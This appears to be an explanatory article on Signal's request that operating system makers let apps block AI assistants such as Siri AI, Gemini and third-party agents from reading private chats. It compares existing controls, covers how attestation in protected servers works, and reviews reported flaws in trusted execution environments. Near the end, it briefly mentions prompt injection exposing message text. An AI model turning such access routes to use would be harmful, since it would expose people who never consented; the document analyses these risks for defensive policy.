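Google gives developers a similar choice about which of their app's functions to offer to agents such as Gemini. Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* describes AppFunctions, the interface for offering them. A food delivery app, for example, might offer a function for repeating an order. Google tells developers that they are "fully in control" of what they offer this way.

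But Gemini may still be able to use an app that does not support AppFunctions. InfoQ (2026) reports that Google has also built a fallback system that operates such apps through their ordinary screens. Google (2026) said in February that this automation needs no work from the developer. The user can watch Gemini's progress and take over at any point, and Gemini is designed to alert the user before it completes a sensitive task such as a purchase.

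These safeguards are for the person giving Gemini the task, not for the app's developer or the other people in a chat. Google's examples involve pizza, shared rides and groceries, and there is no evidence that Gemini has operated Signal in this way. But because of the fallback, declining to build a connection does not necessarily keep Gemini out of a developer's app. In a separate post on security, Google promised that later in 2026 users would be able to turn on app automation for specific apps. Ben could then leave it off for Signal, but Signal's developers could not do this for him.

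Android has one control close to what Signal wants, the accessibilityDataSensitive marking, which guards against agents that use accessibility permissions. Google recommends this or a related protection for any screen that shows personal or financial data. Signal's chats fit that description, so Google could hardly object if Signal used the marking. The related protection guards against other apps that cover the screen to trick people into tapping, and developers who already use it get the accessibility marking automatically.

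Notifications would need a different control. Signal can leave Anna's words out of a notification, but then Ben can't read them there either. An opt-out would have to let the system show him the text without passing it to an assistant. Ben might see "I got the job!" on his lock screen while Gemini received only an alert that Signal had a new message, or nothing at all. Android would also need to distinguish agents from smartwatch apps if Ben wanted to keep reading messages on his watch.

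Apple's rules for websites show why Signal mentions both access and processing. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported in June 2026 that publishers can use a tag called nosnippet to limit how a page appears in Apple's AI output. The tag can only apply to a whole page. Apple's web crawler may still visit a tagged page, and the page can still appear in Spotlight, Siri and Safari. That may be acceptable for a public article, but if an assistant had already received a private chat, a promise not to use the text in answers would come too late.

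The table compares Signal's list with what developers can use now.

| Kind of access | What a control would have to do | What developers have now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen reading | Keep AI from reading the app's window, as an image or as text, while people can still take screenshots | **Apple:** tools for offering content to Siri, and workarounds that block all capture on iPhones. **Google:** FLAG_SECURE, which blocks all screenshots. **Microsoft:** a block on all capture, and a Recall-only control for browsers | An AI-only refusal that any app can use |
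| Files | Keep agents away from the app's data, including agents built into the system | **Apple and Google:** the sandbox on phones. **Apple:** a sandbox on Macs that does not bind every program. **Microsoft:** little separation between ordinary programs. On all of them, apps can encrypt their own data | A documented rule that binds the system's own assistant, and stronger separation on computers |
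| Notifications | Show the text to the user but not to AI | **All three:** the app can leave the text out, which also hides it from the user | A way to mark text as meant only for display |
| Programming interfaces | Let the app offer nothing, and prevent the assistant from getting the same content another way | **Apple:** Spotlight and Siri connections that the developer chooses to build. **Google:** AppFunctions, also optional. **Microsoft:** optional links and labels for Recall | On Android, a refusal that also covers Gemini's automation |
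| Other system frameworks, such as accessibility | Let disability tools read the app while keeping out other agents | **Apple:** iOS keeps ordinary apps from reading others through accessibility; the planned Mac controls are for users. **Google:** accessibilityDataSensitive. **Microsoft:** no such control in its guidance on Recall | A control on computers that developers can set |

### A test for any future offer

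Apple, Google or Microsoft could announce something called a developer opt-out that fixed only part of the problem. Five questions would help to judge it:

1. **Who sets it?** The app's developer should, because a user's choice protects only that user's device.
2. **Is it on by default?** Once the developer has chosen it, users should not have to do anything. Otherwise people who have never heard of the setting will leave their contacts exposed.
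3. **Which routes does it cover?** An assistant that cannot read the screen may still get a message from a notification.
4. **Can people still take screenshots?** If not, some of them will turn the protection off.
5. **Does it bind third-party agents?** In the Reuters test, Muse read Signal messages without any help from Siri AI or Gemini.

No existing control passes on all five questions. The next table applies them to the main controls, including the setting Google has promised for Gemini's automation.

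| Control | Who sets it | On by default | Routes covered | Screenshots still possible | Binds third-party agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded Apps | Each user | No | Siri's access to the screen, search and suggestions | Yes | No |
| Block Siri AI | Signal | Yes | Screen capture | No | Yes, for ordinary screen capture |
| Screen security on Android | Signal or the user | Only after Signal detects an assistant | Screen capture | No | Yes for screenshots, probably not for accessibility |
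| accessibilityDataSensitive | Developer | Yes, once the developer adds it | Accessibility services | Yes | Yes, except declared disability tools |
| Private marking for Recall | Browser developers | Yes in Brave | Recall's snapshots | Yes | No |
| Gemini's app automation setting | Each user | Apparently, since users have to turn automation on | Gemini operating the app | Yes | No |

The most common weakness is coverage. Excluded Apps covers more than one route, but only for Siri. At least one existing control does well on each of the other four questions, so Signal is asking operating system makers to combine abilities that already exist and make them available to any app.

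The opt-out would be hardest to enforce on third-party agents. Apple can program Siri AI to obey it, but Apple did not write Muse. An agent may also use the same functions as a program for remote technical support, so the system needs some way to tell them apart, perhaps a declaration like the one Android uses for disability tools.

Whittaker describes tools against third-party agents such as Muse as a separate "growing need", outside her two numbered requests. Apple could therefore satisfy a narrow reading of the first request by restricting only Siri AI, and Muse could still read the chats on Ben's Mac.

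### The companies' responses

None of the three companies had publicly accepted or rejected the request when Smalley reported on it for The Record on 23 November. Apple did not immediately reply, and the other two declined to comment. This is little evidence of what they intend, since a company may stay silent while negotiating.

Whittaker writes that some makers, "like Google and Apple", are talking with Signal about how their systems should work with privacy-sensitive apps. She does not mention Microsoft among them. She hopes to share more soon and wants the companies to agree on standard approaches across the industry. Only Signal has described the talks, and it has not said whether either company has offered a developer opt-out. Rudra mentioned the same talks on 26 November but reported no new control.

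The companies' past conduct gives some reason for optimism. Apple added Excluded Apps the same year that EFF campaigned for it. Microsoft exempted private browsing from Recall, and Google created a way to mark sensitive content. Apple's next step could be fairly small, because iOS can already keep Siri AI out of an app the user has chosen. Apple could let developers put their own apps on the excluded list by default. This would not cover notifications or Muse, but it would protect people who never open the Siri settings.

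Apple and Google also have a reason to resist. Their assistants are more useful when they can access more apps, and messages contain many of the plans and addresses that an assistant needs. Signal has little power to force a change. jlund wrote in 2025 that Signal would have to stop supporting platforms that were no longer a suitable foundation for private apps. Leaving Windows would hurt some users, but leaving both iPhones and Android would cut Signal off from nearly all its users.

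### The case for leaving the choice to users

An opt-out set by developers would take a decision away from people who want an assistant's help. Ben may be behind on a long group chat and want a summary, or want Siri to put Friday's dinner in his calendar. For some disabled people, an agent may be the easiest way to use the app. Ben could also argue that he may do what he likes with the messages Anna sent him, just as he can already read them aloud to a friend.

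But Ben can accept the risk only for his own messages, and Anna has not accepted it for hers. Unlike a friend, an assistant may also read more than Ben meant to share.

Signal currently balances these interests by protecting chats by default and letting users turn the protection off. If a developer opt-out worked the same way, he could still get his summary, and most of his contacts would stay protected without doing anything. Anna would still be exposed whenever he turned the protection off, but he would have to do that deliberately.

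This compromise would be fairer to Anna if Ben could set the switch separately for each chat. He could then let an assistant summarise a football club's group without letting it read his conversation with her. At present he can only protect all of his chats or none.

The other objection is that an app maker could refuse AI access to keep customers away from a rival's assistant and then call it a privacy measure. Companies outside messaging already restrict agents. SC Media's *Signal blocks AI agents from accessing private messages* (2026) reports that Amazon, Walmart and various financial institutions are putting up barriers against unauthorised AI bots. The Record reported on 12 November that United Airlines would block customers from using AI agents, citing cyber threats.

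These companies may have good security reasons. But a shop could also use an opt-out to stop an assistant from comparing its prices with a competitor's. Meta makes both WhatsApp and Muse. If it could apply an opt-out to particular assistants, it could block Siri AI and Gemini from WhatsApp while still allowing Muse. Apple and Google would have an incentive to enforce the opt-out more strictly against Muse than against their own assistants.

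Requiring an opt-out to apply equally to all outside agents would prevent the most obvious abuse. Meta could still build its own assistant into WhatsApp, because WhatsApp already has the decrypted text on the user's phone.

Signal voluntarily gives users a switch, but a shop might not. Apple, Google and Microsoft could put the switch in the system settings, so that no developer could withhold it. The shop's refusal would then be a default that its customers could change. Ben could also change Signal's default there, perhaps without seeing Signal's warning about his contacts, so the system would need to show a similar warning.

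The argument for a developer opt-out is much stronger for private messages than for a shop's catalogue, because letting an assistant read a list of prices exposes nobody else's conversation. Apple, Google and Microsoft could therefore limit the opt-out to apps that hold other people's private communications, as Microsoft limits its Recall marking to browsers. This would reduce the risk to competition, but the three companies would then decide which apps qualify.

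## The documentation Signal wants, and why protected servers do not settle the matter

Signal could not rely on an opt-out without knowing what the assistants do. Even if Apple let developers keep Siri AI away from their apps' screens, Siri AI might still be able to get the same messages some other way. In her second request, Whittaker therefore asks the system makers for better documentation and technical specifications of their AI agents, "particularly regarding data access and processing".

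The lack of documentation also limits what Signal can do now. Citing Signal's German press release, Reuter reports that the app is using all the protective measures currently available. But Signal can block only the routes it knows about, and an assistant may have a route that nobody outside Apple or Google has noticed.

### What Signal's investigation leaves open

Signal's forensic investigations of Android and iOS took months. In such work, investigators usually give the assistant a test message, then search the phone's storage, logs and network traffic for traces of it. Whittaker's announcement includes neither the method nor any findings, and Signal is not known to have published them elsewhere.

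Apple and Google advertise that their assistants can read an open chat, so those results aren't needed to show it. But Whittaker also writes that sensitive data "is being captured, stored, and made accessible" to local databases or remote servers. Outsiders have only Signal's word on how often either assistant takes in a Signal chat and whether it ever does so unasked.

Signal may have left out the results to avoid revealing details of security flaws, or because it is waiting for the outcome of its talks with Apple and Google. But the results may also be weak, and readers cannot tell which explanation is right. They cannot use the investigation to determine how much the assistants capture until Signal publishes enough for others to repeat it.

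### What a specification would have to answer

Suppose Ben has his chat with Anna open and asks an assistant to suggest a restaurant for Friday. The table lists five questions Signal's developers would need answered about what happens next, alongside what Apple and Google now make public.

| Question | Apple | Google | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a read? | The user calls up Siri and asks about the screen | The user taps "Ask about…", or Gemini decides to look while screen context is on | How Gemini decides, and whether Siri AI ever reads the screen for an unrelated question |
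| What does the assistant take? | The data its software judges necessary for the request | Text from the screen, a screenshot or both | Whether this can include messages outside the visible part of the chat |
| Where does it store the data, and for how long? | Nothing on its protected servers; past Siri conversations remain available to the user | Gemini conversations for 72 hours, even with the history setting off | How long either assistant keeps the screen content itself |
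| When does data leave the device? | When a task needs more computing power than the device has | When Gemini uploads the screen's content | A visible sign before it happens |
| What can the app's developer detect? | Its privacy pages mention nothing | Signal can detect some requests, but not on every phone | A documented warning that works on every phone |

Two Apple privacy pages leave it unclear whether the company can keep transcripts of what people say to Siri AI. On one, dated 14 September 2026, Apple repeats that its servers do not keep requests, though it may collect a request's approximate size, the feature involved and the time it took, without linking these to the user. The other, *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, dates from February, before Siri AI, and allows Apple to keep transcripts of what people say to Siri for up to two years under a random identifier. If Ben says "Remind me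 to congratulate Anna on her new job", the transcript contains her news even if Siri never read the chat.

Ben's own devices may hold further copies of Anna's message. In June Apple announced a Siri app in which users can revisit their conversations across Apple products, so an answer that repeats it might appear on his Mac as well as his iPhone. AppleInsider's *Apple has altered course on using customer data to train its AI* (2026) reports that, starting with iOS 27, Apple asks users to opt in to AI training on their data. A specification would have to state whether that data could include text from another company's app.

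Apple lets users check what has left their device. Ben can turn on a log under Settings > Privacy & Security > Apple Intelligence & PCC Report, then export a file of the requests that went to Apple's protected servers. He could ask Siri AI about a chat with nothing private in it and see whether the request appears in the file. But he can only check after a request has been sent, and Signal can't use the log to find out what happens on other people's phones.

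Google's public answers are less complete, particularly about what notification data it retains. EFF criticises both companies for adding AI features without clearly explaining how to control what information those features access.

### How protected hardware works

Apple's promise that it cannot see the requests on its servers depends on confidential computing, which means processing data inside protected hardware meant to keep the server's operator from seeing it. A server normally has to decrypt data to use it. Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* notes that techniques for calculating on encrypted data exist but require a lot of computation. Protected hardware requires less, and it lets a cloud provider run a server while the chip's maker supplies the protection against that provider.

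Suppose Ben asks an assistant when Anna starts her new job, and the question is too hard for his phone. A protected server would handle it roughly as follows:

1. The server's chip sets aside a protected area and encrypts its memory. The server's main operating system and its administrators cannot read what is inside.
2. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the software in that area, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software. It signs the fingerprint with a key stored in the hardware. The signed statement is called an attestation.
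3. Ben's phone checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with those of software it trusts. If they do not match, the phone sends nothing.
4. If they match, the phone encrypts Ben's question and the relevant messages so that only the protected area can decrypt them.
5. The AI model in the protected area produces an answer, which the server encrypts and sends back to Ben's phone.

perfectforward, in *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, explains that the fingerprint covers everything from the chip's basic software to the application itself. Even a cloud provider with full administrator rights should therefore be unable to read the data or swap the software unnoticed.

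An attestation proves which software is running, but not that the software is harmless. If the approved program saved every message to a disk outside the protected area, the attestation would still succeed, so somebody also has to inspect the program. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes how providers can make this possible by publishing the source code and its fingerprints. Public logs of the attestations let auditors establish later what was running on a given day.

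### Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Google's counterpart

Apple introduced its system, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists five requirements for it, here with a short explanation of each:

- **Stateless computation:** The server uses the data only to answer the request and keeps none of it afterwards.
- **Enforceable guarantees:** Technical limits enforce the privacy promises, so they do not depend on staff following a policy.
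- **No privileged runtime access:** Apple's staff have no special way in, even to fix a fault.
- **Non-targetability:** An attacker should not be able to single out one person's requests without attacking the whole system.
- **Verifiable transparency:** Outside researchers can check that the servers run the software Apple has published.

Apple originally ran the system only on its own chips in its own data centres. In June 2026 it announced an expansion to Google's data centres for the most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning and requests in which the AI uses tools. These servers use Nvidia and Intel chips. Apple says that, in addition to using confidential computing there, it keeps a tamper-evident record of the machines and requires attestations based on at least two independent suppliers for the most sensitive components.

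Google provides the buildings and machines, but Apple controls the software. "Apple devices are only allowed to talk to software that's been signed by Apple," Apple executive Sebastien Marineau-Mes said, according to Claims Journal's *Apple Downplays Concerns Using Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026). If Google changed the program on one of these servers, Ben's iPhone should refuse to use it.

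Apple promised to publish the software for inspection and give researchers access to live servers. The full set of protections was to arrive gradually over the summer. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that an updated security guide would follow later in the year, and that Apple had not disclosed which of Google's cloud regions it was using. Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* argued in June that outsiders must largely take Apple's word that the new arrangement is secure until they can inspect it as they can the original one.

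The log on Ben's iPhone may not resolve this either. In *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*, a developer on Apple's forum asked what evidence users would have of where the system had processed a request. Apple's description of the log does not mention processing location.

Google announced its counterpart, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. Google describes it as a sealed environment on its own chips that even Google cannot look into, and says a phone checks this environment by attestation before connecting. Its first uses included Magic Cue, a feature on Pixel phones that suggests information from the user's apps.

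Gemini may not process screen context on protected servers. Google stores Gemini conversations for 72 hours, which is hard to reconcile with a system that Google cannot look into. Anna should therefore assume that a message Gemini uploads goes to an ordinary Google server unless Google documents otherwise.

### The case for protected servers

People will use the largest AI models even though phones cannot run them. Without protected servers, Ben's question would go to a server whose operator could read it and might keep it for years. On a protected server that works as designed, employees cannot read the request, and no copy remains for a hacker to steal later or for a court to order Apple to hand over.

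Refusing to use AI for anything private also has a downside. In *Meta AI's Incognito Chat*, Barczentewicz gives the example of a person with a worrying symptom who never asks an AI about it because they don't feel safe doing so. Barczentewicz argues that people need protection with a credible technical basis to feel safe, not just a provider's promise. Attestation provides that basis, because Ben's phone checks the server's software before sending anything.

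*TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be* points out that Signal itself relies on this type of hardware for contact discovery, which finds the people in a user's address book who also have Signal. That would make it hard for Whittaker to call the technology worthless, and she writes only that it is "not a complete solution".

Apple could add that Signal users on iPhones already trust it. Apple writes the software that draws Anna's message on Ben's screen, and a dishonest Apple could copy the message there without any assistant. With Private Cloud Compute, Ben has to trust the same company for one more step, and researchers have more opportunity to check that step than they do with most cloud services. This is a good reply to anyone who fears that Apple is secretly collecting chats, but a weaker one to the concern that each additional place where a message is readable is another place where something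 can go wrong.

### Known weaknesses

Systems of this kind go wrong fairly often. Meta uses protected hardware for AI features in WhatsApp, such as message summaries. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that a security audit before launch found several flaws that undermined the promised privacy. Meta has fixed them. Trail of Bits concluded that such hardware is no "silver bullet", since attackers can exploit anything the attestation doesn't cover.

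Miller describes two incidents at smaller AI providers in November 2026. One provider had left a server in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At the other, an attacker exploited a flaw in software inside the protected area, although the hardware worked as intended. Volunteers reviewing that provider's software had noticed part of the problem months earlier but missed the steps the attacker used. In a separate case, Miller and other reviewers overlooked a weakness in another service's encryption.

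The hardware has limits as well. *TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be* discusses recent attacks on Intel and AMD chips by people with physical access to the machines. The manufacturers do not intend their products to withstand such attacks, which is a problem for an AI service because the company that runs the data centre always has physical access.

None of these findings shows that anyone has broken Private Cloud Compute. Apple has far more resources than the small providers in Miller's account, and it offers rewards to researchers who find flaws in the system. They do show that the claim "not even the operator can read it" depends on chips, software and settings, any of which can fail. End-to-end encryption also depends on software without serious bugs, but Signal doesn't have to send readable messages to a server and protect them there.

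### Who can read the data, and whether it should have left Signal

Signal's main objection would remain even if the hardware were perfect. Whittaker writes that confidential computing leaves providers to decide how far the privacy guarantees go, if there are any. For example, Apple may have preserved every protection when it expanded into Google's data centres, but neither Signal nor its users had a say in the decision. Apple also decides which software iPhones trust. Since it publishes that software, researchers could notice if a new version kept more data, but Signal could not stop Apple from releasing it.

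EFF published a similar criticism two months before Signal's announcement. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) point out that encryption cannot guarantee what happens to a message after it reaches a phone. They are less concerned about AI features when all the computing happens on the device, but they doubt that protected hardware solves the problem when the computing moves to a company's server.

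dkg, in *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, is harsher about Meta's system for WhatsApp, calling the foundations of confidential cloud computing shaky, especially against an opponent as powerful as the company running it. dkg's advice to people who want AI in their chats is to run it on their own devices. EFF wants Apple to offer a setting for this, according to *The Excluded Apps setting for Siri AI in iOS 27.2*, so that users could keep the AI features that work on the device and turn off the rest.

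If Anna's message were processed on the device, no server would receive it, so no server operator could read it. That would still leave open whether the message should have left Signal, the app she chose for it. Siri AI would have her news about the job and could repeat it in a summary or use it in an email that Ben asks it to write. Prompt injection could also expose the text, because encryption, as Scientific American points out, cannot stop an assistant from misusing the access it has.

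If Apple's servers work as the company describes, Anna has little reason to fear that its staff will read about her new job. But she did not agree to give the news to Siri AI, and no attestation about the servers can establish her consent. EFF argues that AI built into a device should never access encrypted conversations unless the user has opted in, but even under that rule, Ben could opt in without asking her.
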